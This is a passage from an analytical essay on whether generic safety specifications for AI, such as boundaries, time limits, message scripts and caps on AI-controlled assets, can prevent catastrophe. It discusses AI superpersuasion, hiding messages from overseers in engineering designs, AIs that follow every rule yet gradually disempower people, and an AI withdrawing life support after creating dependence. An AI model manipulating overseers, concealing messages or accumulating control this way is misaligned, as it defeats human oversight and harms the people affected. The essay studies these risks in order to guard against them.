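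They also studied what happens when people regularly revise the objective. If a system could waste resources arbitrarily, switching it off at once would give the best worst-case outcome. If it doesn't waste resources, people can secure steady improvement by always including in the objective the attributes where an extra unit currently does the most good. This requires the system to change the world slowly enough for people to respond, and not to hinder their revisions. In the town example, people would stop or redirect the system midway. Dalrymple's time limits create similar opportunities, but people can use them only if they notice that they left out the flood defences. The theorem is therefore strong evidence against combining a fixed, incomplete list with an open-ended task, but much weaker evidence against a list that also bounds the task and limits side effects.

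### Duties and disasters

The critic who doubts that any finite set of rules could ensure existential safety also argues from moral philosophy. The critic regards ethics as a style of behaviour that can be described by many theories, perhaps infinitely many, and thinks no single rule captures it. The critic's examples include a surgeon who rightly cuts into a patient, the killing of Hitler in 1940, and an AI that respects every boundary but abandons people who have come to depend on it.

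The surgeon is a poor counterexample, because the patient consents, and a rule that forbade surgery would be too strict rather than unsafe. The Hitler case is harder, because obeying the rule lets someone else cause a catastrophe. A defender of boundaries suggested minimising total violations, but disliked how close that comes to utilitarianism. The general argument, that safety needs endlessly many rules because ethical situations vary so much, is less convincing than the cases, since one rule can cover endlessly many situations, as a speed limit does for journeys.

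The philosopher William D'Alessandro gives a more detailed argument in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024). He argues that several standard versions of deontology, the family of moral theories based on duties and prohibitions instead of the overall value of outcomes, could lead an AI to favour human extinction. This is despite the great weight deontology puts on not harming people, which makes it look like a natural guide for a safe machine.

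Moderate deontology treats the reasons against causing harm as much stronger than the reasons for providing a benefit. Having a child creates someone who will both suffer and enjoy life, and on this view the enjoyment may not outweigh the suffering. An AI that reasoned this way could conclude that procreation is wrong. A duty not to kill might not stop it from acting on that conclusion if it understood the duty as one to minimise its own wrongs over time. If it expected people to use it to create 10²³ new beings, it might disable the roughly 10¹⁰ people now alive to prevent this. An AI with stricter scruples might just persuade people to stop having children.

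Contractualist deontology forbids imposing serious harm on people without their consent. Nobody can consent to being born and exposed to life's harms, so an AI could conclude that the theory forbids having children, which would lead to human extinction. Few people would agree to principles that require extinction, but an AI certain of its own principles could dismiss their objections as unreasonable.

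Under non-aggregative deontology, many deaths are not worse than one. Some of its defenders would settle a conflict by flipping a coin weighted by the number of people on each side. If the choice were between the extinction of humanity and the loss of half of it, this method would result in extinction one time in three.

Libertarian deontology is closest to boundary preservation, because it rests on self-ownership and forbids interfering with people without their consent. D'Alessandro thinks it may avoid some of these problems, since creating a person doesn't obviously mean using them. But it doesn't easily rule out a monopolist buying up a scarce vital resource, or a hobbyist engineering a deadly virus in a garage. Many libertarians would restrict property rights in such cases, but D'Alessandro doubts that any simple principle would prevent the catastrophes and still protect a robust right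 to self-ownership.

Most of these dangers require an AI that reasons from moral principles and acts on its conclusions. A safety specification only rules out some actions, and doesn't give the system the goal of reducing wrongdoing. The danger returns if designers turn a prohibition into a goal. Dalrymple's night watchman, for example, maximises a score that depends only on the worst-treated citizen. Fewer citizens can never lower that score. Killing someone would count as a violation, but gently discouraging births would not, so the score would give the watchman no reason to object if humanity dwindled away.

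D'Alessandro's discussion of absolute prohibitions applies more directly to safety specifications. If an AI's principles included "never kill people" and this banned all risk of death, it would forbid almost everything, because almost every action has some tiny chance of killing someone. Guaranteed-safe AI avoids this problem by using a probability threshold. But a threshold doesn't help an AI that must choose between two forbidden actions, such as causing a thousand deaths or causing extinction. Dalrymple's graded features are a partial answer, because they score a massacre as worse than an accident, but they don't settle how to compare violations of different features.

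### Criticism from engineers

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, raises the same problem with the proposal to prove that a machine that makes DNA will not produce harmful sequences. Somebody would first have to specify fully what counts as harm. A sequence could cause harm as the genome of a new virus or by being inserted directly into human cells, and a definition that covered one route might miss the other.

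Ammann's defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, offers a narrower property. To show that a virus can't infect people, engineers would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and prove that none of them lets the virus in. This check is conservative, as it would also exclude some useful gene therapies. But a disease that destroyed the world's wheat would pass because it wouldn't need to enter a human cell. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe proposal, prefers to let the machine make only sequences that a safety board has approved, so that the board judges what is harmful and no formal definition is needed.

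Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, sees substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that guaranteed-safe AI moves the safety problem around without solving it. He would rather researchers worked directly on what could go wrong and why. In a comment on Ammann's defence, he added that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI to argue that it is important. A short generic list is one way to connect these two arguments, so it matters a great deal whether the list is complete.

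Ammann answers that the aim is safety engineering, not full alignment with human intentions. Engineers specify which states of the world a system must avoid, and specify its performance separately. They then look for a plan that reaches a target state without entering a forbidden one, which control engineers call a reach-avoid problem. One advantage is that the task is bounded, because the system can reach the target and stop. She adds that stating what people intend is difficult in most approaches to AI safety, and that different people can at least inspect an explicit specification.

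That is a good defence of guaranteed-safe AI but not of a short generic list. Ammann describes the forbidden states as inherently specific to the context, so somebody still has to work them out for each use.

### What also counts against local properties

Several of these arguments also apply to deployment-specific properties. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers any objective that omits something people value, however many attributes it includes. A local specification is also finite, and whoever writes it must choose thresholds and decide what to do when every available action breaks a rule. Hatfield-Dodds's gaps between properties, specifications and reality also exist in a specific deployment, such as a power station.

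Local properties have an advantage because a narrow system can affect fewer things. A grid controller's specification needs to cover only what the grid can damage, so the comparison with specifying all human values is much less worrying. The second theorem also requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough to be disastrous. If a controller can only open and close circuit breakers, its specification may omit the local library, but the worst the controller can do there is cut the power.

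This advantage comes from the limits on what the controller can do, not from having a complete list, so it shrinks if the operator later lets the controller buy fuel, hire contractors and negotiate with other companies.

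## Catastrophe through persuasion

Superpersuasion is the catastrophe most often said to be one that no generic safety property can rule out. In this scenario, an AI uses ordinary conversation, with no force and few resources, to change what people believe and want until they adopt its goals. This requires a system that can talk to people, so a controller that can only open circuit breakers couldn't do it.

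Suppose the AI that runs a town's waterworks also answers residents' questions. Over a year of friendly chats, it convinces nearly everyone that it should control the budget, the schools and the police. Its words reach people through their eyes and ears, which Critch's definition of a boundary allows, so they count as zero infiltration. The effect is reversible in the sense that residents could change their minds. The chats use little electricity, so a limit on energy use would not prevent them. A limit on authority would forbid the handover, but the people who set the limit now want to raise it. They also renew the system when its time limit expires. Consent and time limits both rely on human decisions, which the AI has already influenced.

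A penalty on side effects would cover harmful persuasion if it counted changes in people's opinions, but it would then also cover harmless changes, such as a resident learning to read a flood map.

### What a rule about speech has to separate

A rule against all influence would forbid teaching, medical advice and warnings. A usable rule has to distinguish good influence from bad, but the obvious candidates forbid some good influence and allow some bad influence. The cases in this table are invented.

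| Candidate rule | Good influence it forbids | Bad influence it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Never change anyone's beliefs by much at once. | A doctor convinces a man that his indigestion is a heart attack. | A system nudges him a little every day for ten years. |
| State only true facts. | A teacher uses a made-up story to explain fairness. | A seller mentions only the facts that favour the product. |
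| Get consent first. | A stranger shouts that a tree is falling. | A cult remakes the beliefs of a man who signed up for its course. |
| Make sure the person approves afterwards. | A friend talks a drinker out of driving, and the drinker never forgives it. | The cult's new member is delighted with the result. |

Combining the rules would close some of the gaps on the right, but it would also forbid everything in the middle column.

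### Wei Dai's objection

In August 2023, a commenter on Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* described a catastrophe in which "AI-powered memetic warfare" leaves everyone effectively insane. *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, a record of Dalrymple's discussions, identifies the commenter as Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI alignment. Dai thought this catastrophe was among the hardest to specify formally and called it "values-complete or metaphilosophy-complete", which roughly means that anyone who could specify it could also specify human values or explain what makes philosophical reasoning correct.

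Dai reasons that a manipulative argument tries to convince people of something wrong, so recognising one requires knowing what is wrong according to people's actual values or sound philosophical reasoning. A short list of safety properties was supposed to work without knowledge of either.

For example, suppose an operation would free a patient from pain but probably shorten her life. Her surgeon presents the facts in the order most likely to win her agreement, and she agrees. He has helped her make a good decision if she cares most about comfort, but steered her into a bad one if she cares most about seeing her grandchildren grow up. The transcript could be the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the transcript can distinguish them.

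This is a strong argument against any rule that tries to separate good influence from bad exactly. But a safety property doesn't have to be exact. It can forbid both versions of the surgeon's speech, as long as some useful work remains possible. Dalrymple's answers all use this approach.

### Accepting only descriptive claims

His first answer is to limit how a superintelligent system communicates with the people who oversee it. The system stays inside a secure computer, and its overseers accept only arguments that a particular controller, much smaller than the system, would satisfy the specification in the agreed model of the world. These arguments don't address what people ought to want. People settle that earlier, while drafting the specification, with help from AI assistants that are no smarter than humans.

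Dalrymple's list also limits the use of human feedback. People look at simulated consequences only to spot safety properties they have forgotten. The search for a controller doesn't optimize for their approval, so it lacks the usual pressure toward plans that merely look good.

This answer works well for the channel it covers, because a proof checker can't be persuaded, but it leaves two other channels open. The drafting assistants discuss with people what those people should want, and the only protection against persuasion in these discussions is that the assistants aren't too clever. The controller may also talk to the public after its release, and a purely descriptive proof can be about a controller that does this.

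### Assuming little about how people behave

For the released controller, Dalrymple relies on the same Knightian uncertainty about people that is meant to stop a system from making its own forecast come true. The world model contains few assumptions about how people will respond to a message.

Suppose the water system can either repair the treatment plant or persuade residents to boil their water. In the model, residents can ignore any message, so in the worst case the persuasion plan achieves nothing. The repair plan works regardless of what residents think of it, so the system chooses repair. It never learns which words would have persuaded them, because the model doesn't contain that information.

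This is valuable because it removes a reason to persuade, but it doesn't guarantee that the system's words are harmless. Suppose the specification adds that no message may drive a resident insane. A fully agnostic model allows any reaction to any message, so the verifier has to reject every plan that includes a message, even "The water will be off from nine until noon." Without the added property, the verifier lets every message through. It can approve some messages and reject others only if its model rules out some human reactions.

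A commenter on Ammann's defence of guaranteed-safe AI asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The modellers of the chocolate warehouse could add a margin to known temperature extremes, but nobody knows the limits of what a sentence can do to a person. Experiments cover only sentences that somebody has already tried, and a very capable persuader would look for others.

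The commenter suspected that the proposal meant either not building such systems or using them only where people could verify the results, and wanted an estimate of how much valuable work these limits would still allow. Ammann had already accepted much of this by ruling out chatbots. She describes the approach as a way to contain systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly because they could model and exploit human psychology.

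Dalrymple also acknowledged that somebody could get around his safeguard by replacing the agnostic model with a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language. The superintelligent system would still make only descriptive claims, but the resulting controller would probably try to change people's values after its release. Dalrymple counts this as misuse and would prevent it with worldwide limits on computing power, so the protection comes from outside the specification.

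Dai then raised the problem of butterfly effects. Another reader gave a partial reply, arguing that propaganda may be unnecessary if the world has already agreed to follow the system's plans, and that a time limit makes a plan less likely to change people's values as a side effect. The reader accepted that some interference would happen anyway. The people affected would then help write the next specification, so small shifts in their values could build up from one period to the next without anyone approving the total change.

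### A script instead of a conversation

Joe Collman, the critic who had compared safety specifications to specifications of human values, suggested concentrating on mental influence in his 2024 exchange with Dalrymple. He asked what specification would let his ideas change radically without letting him be driven insane. He thought formalising boundaries was achievable but clearly not enough.

Dalrymple did not offer such a specification. He replied that, until researchers solve the full problem of aligning AI with human values, very capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving agreed goals in the world. Under this rule, a homeowner may come to like solar power after seeing a lower bill, but the system that installed the panels shouldn't argue for it. He and Collman largely agree about open conversation, since Dalrymple accepted that a general-purpose chatbot that capable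 could be safe only after the alignment problem was solved.

They disagree about how much can be done without it. Dalrymple's example is a fleet of robots that install solar panels, don't harm animals or permanently alter buildings, and talk to people only through a highly structured script. He thinks engineers could specify this job without leaving the system unable to act.

A script is much easier to check than a conversation. If it has 40 approved sentences, with blanks for times and addresses, people can read them all, and a verifier can prove that the robots never send anything else. Like Moon and Varshney's guarantee for file access, this guarantee would hold whatever the AI's goals. "Send only approved messages" is also a generic property, although the approved messages must be specified for each system. A short list of generic properties can therefore rule out persuasion through the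 system's own messages, provided that the system can't compose them freely.

Collman still thought a malicious superintelligence could manipulate people indirectly. Dalrymple himself had pointed out that it could hide messages in irrelevant details of its engineering designs. He proposed training that penalises needless complexity and favouring some designs over others that are equally complex, and he hoped to fund an experiment on this by the end of 2025. Collman answered that a system can also manipulate people by leaving things out. He thought manipulation without added complexity would be very hard, but expected such systems to be able to do many very hard things.

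Ammann's stricter remedy for hidden messages is to require a proof that the system's solution is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit. Where several answers are acceptable, engineers could limit how much information the choice carries. A choice among 1,024 acceptable designs carries at most 10 bits, far too little for an argument. But a thousand such choices could carry 10,000 bits, about 200 words of ordinary text, so the limit has to cover the system's whole output over time.

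The script restrains only the system that follows it, and Dalrymple conceded that jobs like installing solar panels would not end the period in which someone else's AI could cause a catastrophe.

### How persuasive AI already is

Most people encounter AI through open conversation, which these answers exclude. ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February 2026, according to a December DoNews report citing Bloomberg (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*).

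The largest experiment on persuasion by such systems, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat with a model that tried to persuade them. A conversation moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. With GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

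Models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, its accuracy fell slightly but it became no more persuasive. The most persuasive settings produced more falsehoods, but the falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. A fully accurate system might therefore be nearly as persuasive, which weakens the case for a rule that permits only true statements.

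A second team led by Kobi Hackenburg compared AI with expert humans in four experiments with 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the experiment on charitable giving, the AI raised donations by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

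This evidence weakens Dalrymple's first answer. He wanted the assistants that help draft a specification to be no smarter than humans, but an AI can be more persuasive than expert humans without being superintelligent. The assistants' persuasiveness therefore needs a separate limit.

The same experiments suggest what that limit could be. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. A cap on words per minute is generic and easy to implement and verify. But a capped AI would still be as persuasive as a champion debater and could hold millions of conversations at once.

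Listeners' own judgment gave them little protection, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt their partner had lied. Warnings may help somewhat. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before the conversation made people harder to persuade.

Influence is also difficult to measure, which is a problem for any specification meant to limit it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures.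 In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second, giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. A verifier that measured only opinions could therefore approve a system that was very good at getting people to act.

Some of this influence does people good. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists about a policy discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds. Their views moved an average of 0.84 standard deviations towards the economists'. People who had first read that the model was biased against their party moved less. A rule strict enough to prevent manipulation might also have prevented these corrections.

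None of these results comes close to superpersuasion, which would make people reliably adopt whatever goals the AI had. The participants were paid for their attention, and signing a petition takes little effort. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

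The experiments provide less evidence about the slow version of the scenario, in which many systems gradually shape a culture. A lasting shift of 1.9 points from a single 14-minute chat is small. These studies don't show whether the shifts would add up or level off for someone who talks to an AI every day.

### What would settle the dispute

Dai's objection would be much weaker if somebody wrote a rule for open conversation that stopped manipulation without depending on human values. Researchers could test such a rule with the methods of these experiments. They would choose questions with known answers, randomly assign an AI to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and reward it for changing minds while obeying the rule. Under a good rule, the AI would still shift people's beliefs a long way towards right answers, but hardly at all towards wrong ones. It would be a warning sign if the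 AI could shift beliefs equally far in both directions, because superpersuasion works for any goal.

A rule that passed would cover only questions of fact, because questions of value have no agreed answers to test against. It would not protect the surgeon's patient, and Dai's objection would still apply to cases like hers. If every candidate rule failed even on facts, the case for restricting very capable systems to scripts would be much stronger.

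Testing the slow version requires longer trials. Researchers could follow daily users for a year or more, measure what they do as well as what they say, and randomise whole schools or workplaces, because people pass on opinions to others who never spoke to the AI. A reassuring result would apply only to persuaders about as capable as the ones in the trial.

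## Catastrophe built from permitted steps

An AI that persuades people to give up power has to send them messages, which somebody could examine. The economic squeeze Dalrymple describes leaves less to examine because it consists of ordinary purchases. In *AI Neorealism*, he expects that several interacting systems would most likely cause it.

Suppose an AI system that manages farmland offers a good price for a field to a retiring farmer, who reads the contract and signs it. The sale crosses no boundary, leaves the neighbours' lives unchanged, and can be reversed if the farmer buys the field back. The system stays within its budget and completes the purchase before its time limit. The sale therefore satisfies all five generic properties. Other systems buy warehouses, power stations and blocks of flats on equally fair terms. After enough sales, people have money but own almost nothing that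 produces food, heat or housing, and they have little say in what the economy makes.

### Limits that don't add up

Suppose engineers prohibit each system from shifting more than 0.1% of an economy's assets into AI control in a year. One system would need 500 years to shift half the assets, but 500 systems could do it in one year, and every one of them would pass verification. A limit of 0.001% would raise the number of systems needed to 50,000, but software is easy to copy.

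Such a limit also depends on what counts as one system, since a company running 500 copies of a model could call them one system or 500. *How to Count AIs* (2026) addresses how to tell AI agents apart so that the law can assign liability. It discusses AI-run corporations, accepts that successful ones would accumulate resources, and leaves much of the remedy to politics, since people could still vote and regulate AI.

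Even if every part of a system has a property, the whole system may not. Some rules do carry over. For example, if each robot in a fleet sends only approved messages, then the fleet sends only approved messages. But limits on amounts don't carry over, because amounts add up. Two factories can each release a harmless amount of a chemical into the same river, and the combined amount can be fatal to people who drink the water downstream.

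Steps that are each reversible can also be irreversible in combination. Suppose a country hands 100 waterworks to AI controllers and keeps a reserve of 100 people trained to run them by hand. Each waterworks would need 20 of these people. Engineers can prove for each waterworks that people could take it back within a month. But the reserve can staff only five at once, so the country can't reverse all 100 handovers together.

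A limit on purchases would also fail if AI systems bought nothing from people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes an economy in which people and AI both accumulate capital and AI respects human property. The human share still gradually vanishes because the AI part of the economy grows faster. Suppose people start with 99% of all capital, which grows by 3% a year, while the AI systems' 1% grows by 15%. After about 42 years each side owns half, and people own more than three times as much as they did at the start. After 84 years they own about 12 times as much, but their share is below 1%.

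Coordinating the systems under one controller wouldn't necessarily help. *The Veto Variable* (2026) models a single agent that has to respect human welfare. Even without competitors or a misaligned goal, the agent can reach a state in which people keep formal authority but can no longer use it. This supports Dalrymple's suspicion that a single agent trained not to use force could carry out the squeeze.

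### Dependence followed by withdrawal

Roman Leventov, the critic who doubted that any finite set of rules could ensure existential safety, described a harsher case in which AI automates the whole economy and waits until people have completely lost the ability to run it. It then suddenly stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive, and they die. Leventov calls this an evil betrayal that would still respect everyone's boundaries.

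Dalrymple's own test for boundaries supports Leventov's reading, because a system that withholds a cure from a dying person pierces no boundary under that test. Penalties on side effects may also miss the withdrawal. If engineers compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, as Krakovna and colleagues did to protect the rescued vase, a system that stops work gets no penalty, because stopping counts as doing nothing.

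Dalrymple's baseline, the course of the world without powerful AI, does better at first. In the first year, people could still run the waterworks themselves, so mass death would be an enormous departure from the baseline. But if engineers make a new forecast each time they renew the system, the year-20 forecast of the world without the AI will include mass death, because people can no longer run the waterworks. A system that stops working would then match the forecast exactly.

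The loss of ability can be too slow to notice at any one renewal. If half the remaining trained operators leave every five years and nobody replaces them, about 3% leave during each 90-day period, and only one in sixteen is left after 20 years.

A time limit makes this case worse because it requires the system to stop. If every controller in the country shuts down on schedule and nobody can take over, the shutdown is itself a catastrophe, even without malice. Dalrymple's proposed guarantees of food, water and air would forbid a withdrawal while the system is running, but they don't cover who provides these things once it has stopped.

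### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people could lose control without anyone seizing it. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. Voting and consumer choice matter, but so does the need for human workers, which disappears if AI does the work better.

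Wages make up about 60% of American output and consumer spending about 70%. People decide much of what firms produce by spending money, which most of them earn by working. If wages disappear, firms have less reason to make what people want. The economy could still grow quickly while most of its activity served AI operations, and people might eventually be unable to afford land and energy.

Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, so a culture that destroyed its members tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, spread and select ideas would remove that limit. States need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Countries funded by oil already depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. A state funded by AI profits and policed by AI could depend on its citizens, and answer to them, even less.

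Each of these systems can weaken the others. If a government replaces lost wages with payments to citizens, it gains leverage over people whose taxes used to support it. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a reply to critics, compares such remedies to a shell game because each is reasonable alone but moves the burden to another system that is also losing its need for people.

The most important claim for safety specifications is that all this can happen while every AI system meets its own specification. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes a process with no single responsible agent and no defining event, so a verifier has no forbidden act to look for. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process. The idea has since reached the general public through CBS News'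 *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026), which suggested it might be the hardest such scenario to stop.

Dependence on AI isn't a catastrophe in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls surviving people permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have permanently lost every realistic way to restore it. It adds that deciding which kinds of influence matter, and whose, involves value judgments.

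### Would people let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the main economic objection, that people would still own the capital. Wages might vanish, but profits would go to human shareholders, who could have AI invest for them and tax anything AI systems earned. This would concentrate power in a few people without taking it from everyone. The critic guesses that, if developers solve technical alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

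Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but someone who lives on capital can't. Owners can also lose control of what they formally own. British officials, for example, still collect customs duties in the king's name, though the king no longer decides how to spend them. A commenter objected that kings lost this power through civil war and revolution, which resembles a violent takeover more than gradual drift.

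That objection is fair to the history, but the case for concentration doesn't show that the short list of properties is enough. If a few hundred shareholders end up controlling everything through fair trades, the properties have still failed to protect everyone else.

The critic also thinks that people could respond as the problem developed, with help from AI, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be a very good outcome. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) similarly objects, from sociology, that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that slows it, such as protest, political conflict and changes in what people think AI is for. He expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause major upheavals itself.

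People probably would resist, at least where they could see the damage. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how governments might rush to relieve visible crises while a slow loss of economic influence continues unnoticed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control may go unnoticed until people have ceded authority. A specification shouldn't rely on resistance unless it also protects people's means of resisting.

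### What researchers have measured

The evidence so far covers individuals and toy worlds much better than whole societies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that they could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

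In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers couldn't determine why. Users rated these conversations higher than average. Some had sent messages written by the AI and later regretted them. This is a problem for any safety property that relies on consent, because people may welcome the conversations that weaken their control. But Sharma and colleagues distinguish this from the more permanent loss of influence described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which can't be measured from any collection of chats.

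*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that helped one user in gridworlds shared with a bystander. The assistant reduced the bystander's power to act in between 27% and 96% of the randomly generated worlds, depending on its objective and abilities. An assistant can therefore serve its user well while taking options from someone who never agreed to it. The gridworlds don't show how often this happens in real life.

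At the scale of a country, researchers disagree even about what to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and of major corporate decisions. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that such figures don't distinguish losing control to AI from using it as a tool, since a programmer who uses AI for all their code may be more powerful than before. Aggregate wealth can also mislead. In the model from *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), AI agents can divert resources faster than productivity grows, so the economy looks prosperous until it suddenly fails. The model also allows a stable economy in which agents produce enough to pay for themselves and greatly increase human consumption.

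### Promises and institutions

Lakin suggested that breaking a promise is itself a boundary violation. If Alice promises Bob something, he plans his life around it, so she takes something from him if she breaks her word. On this view, an AI that had agreed to support people and then stopped would be committing theft.

Lakin's rule covers Leventov's case only if the AI made a promise, and people can become dependent on a service that never promised to continue. Even a contract may not help. Suppose the operator of the waterworks must give 12 months' notice, but training new staff takes three years. The operator can give the required notice and still leave the town without water. The rule also defines the boundary by what the parties agreed, which differs for each deployment, rather than by something measurable in bits of information.

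Another answer, which Dalrymple left open in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, is to draw boundaries around institutions and communities as well as people. Such a boundary could stop an AI from hacking a town council or forging its votes. It wouldn't stop a company's shareholders from voting to sell, or the council from following AI advice for 20 years, because advice arrives through the council's normal channels. Once AI systems run an institution, its boundary also protects them from the people outside.

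Dalrymple's most ambitious rule, against excluding humans from cooperation, is more relevant to the squeeze. It might forbid AI firms from trading only with one another. But in the cooperative game he proposed, a human could play every round while their share of the winnings shrank towards zero.

### Capping the total

The arithmetic problem has an arithmetic solution. Suppose a regulator decides that AI systems may control at most 10% of an economy's assets in total. It gives each system i a quota qᵢ and makes sure that the quotas never add up to more than the cap:

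q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ ≤ 10%

Each verifier then only has to check that its own system stays within its quota. With 500 systems and equal quotas, each gets 0.02%. A new system can get a quota only after another system's quota is reduced. The cap applies to the share AI controls, so it also covers growth that happens without purchases.

The cap is generic in form, but it is no longer a property of any single system. Somebody has to issue the quotas, find unregistered systems and decide what "control" means. For example, if human savers own all of a pension fund but AI makes every investment decision, the AI controls none of the fund when control is defined as ownership and all of it when control is defined as making the decisions.

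Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI ownership, among other measures, but expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a limit costs companies, the harder they will work to get around it, and a country that adopts one may fall behind those that don't.

A tax would be a milder restraint. *Position* (2026) argues for taxing AI by the token, the unit of text that language models process, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The money could support people who have lost their wages. However, a government that relied on the tax for revenue would need its citizens less, as governments that rely on oil revenue do.

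### Keeping the ability to take over

A rule that people must remain able to run essential services deals directly with Leventov's case. For each service j, let Tⱼ be the time people need to restore a survivable level without the AI, and Sⱼ the time that stored supplies would last. The rule is:

Tⱼ ≤ Sⱼ for every essential service j, even if all of them stop at once

A town that stores three days' water can survive the AI's withdrawal if its operators can take over in two days, but not if they now need ten. The last part of the rule matters because pumps need electricity, power stations need spare parts, and every service may need the same trained people. Towns could test this with drills in which operators work without the AI, which would reveal a shortage of operators years before a real withdrawal.

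Ordinary performance figures won't reveal a loss of unaided ability. Suppose a person could once achieve 60 alone, now achieves 80 with AI, and would manage only 20 if the AI stopped. Comparing 80 with 60 shows an improvement but misses the drop from 60 to 20 in what the person can do alone. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures one person's loss of control against what they could originally have achieved alone, and lists a similar limitation because unaided ability fades with disuse.

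The rule can't protect every skill. Sharma and colleagues note that sailors who rely on satellite navigation and forget how to steer by the stars haven't necessarily lost any power. Somebody therefore has to choose which services count as essential in each place. The rule would also become harder to meet as AI improved. If AI farming supported a larger population than people could feed without it, no amount of training would make T small enough. People would then need a backup AI that they controlled and that was independent of the systems it might replace.

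Being able to run a service also doesn't give people the right to run it. In the squeeze, a town might have sold its waterworks but still have plenty of trained operators.

### Freedom from domination

D'Alessandro has pointed people who work on boundaries to republican political theory, which distinguishes between freedom from interference and freedom from domination. In the standard example, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still dominated, because the master could interfere at any time. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to AI and describes domination as subjection to arbitrary and unaccountable power.

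Boundary preservation is mainly a rule against interference. A rule against domination would also restrict what AI systems could do to people, even if they never did it. One version might be:

For every group C of AI systems, and for everything C could do, people have a response that keeps everyone above a minimum m.

The rule applies to groups, so it doesn't depend on adding up separate guarantees. In the farmland example, no single system could starve anybody, but all of them together could, so they violate the rule well before anyone goes hungry. In Leventov's case, the rule is violated as soon as people can no longer manage without the AI, possibly decades before the withdrawal. No other property considered here is violated so early in both cases.

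The wording is generic, but the minimum, m, has to include more than survival. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in one possible future to cattle, which get food and shelter from a system they neither understand nor influence. That future would satisfy m if m covered only food and shelter. Including political influence would require someone to define influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of a remote control for the universe with unlabelled buttons, which offers unlimited options but very little power. People also need time to notice what the AI is doing, and a way to respond that AI hasn't persuaded them to give up.

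Proving such a property would be much harder than proving that a system stays within a quota. The verifier would need a sound model of everything any group of AI systems could do to a society, including methods nobody has thought of. Such a model is feasible for a few controllers that can only open and close circuit breakers, but far beyond present methods for thousands of general-purpose agents that can trade, hire people and write software.

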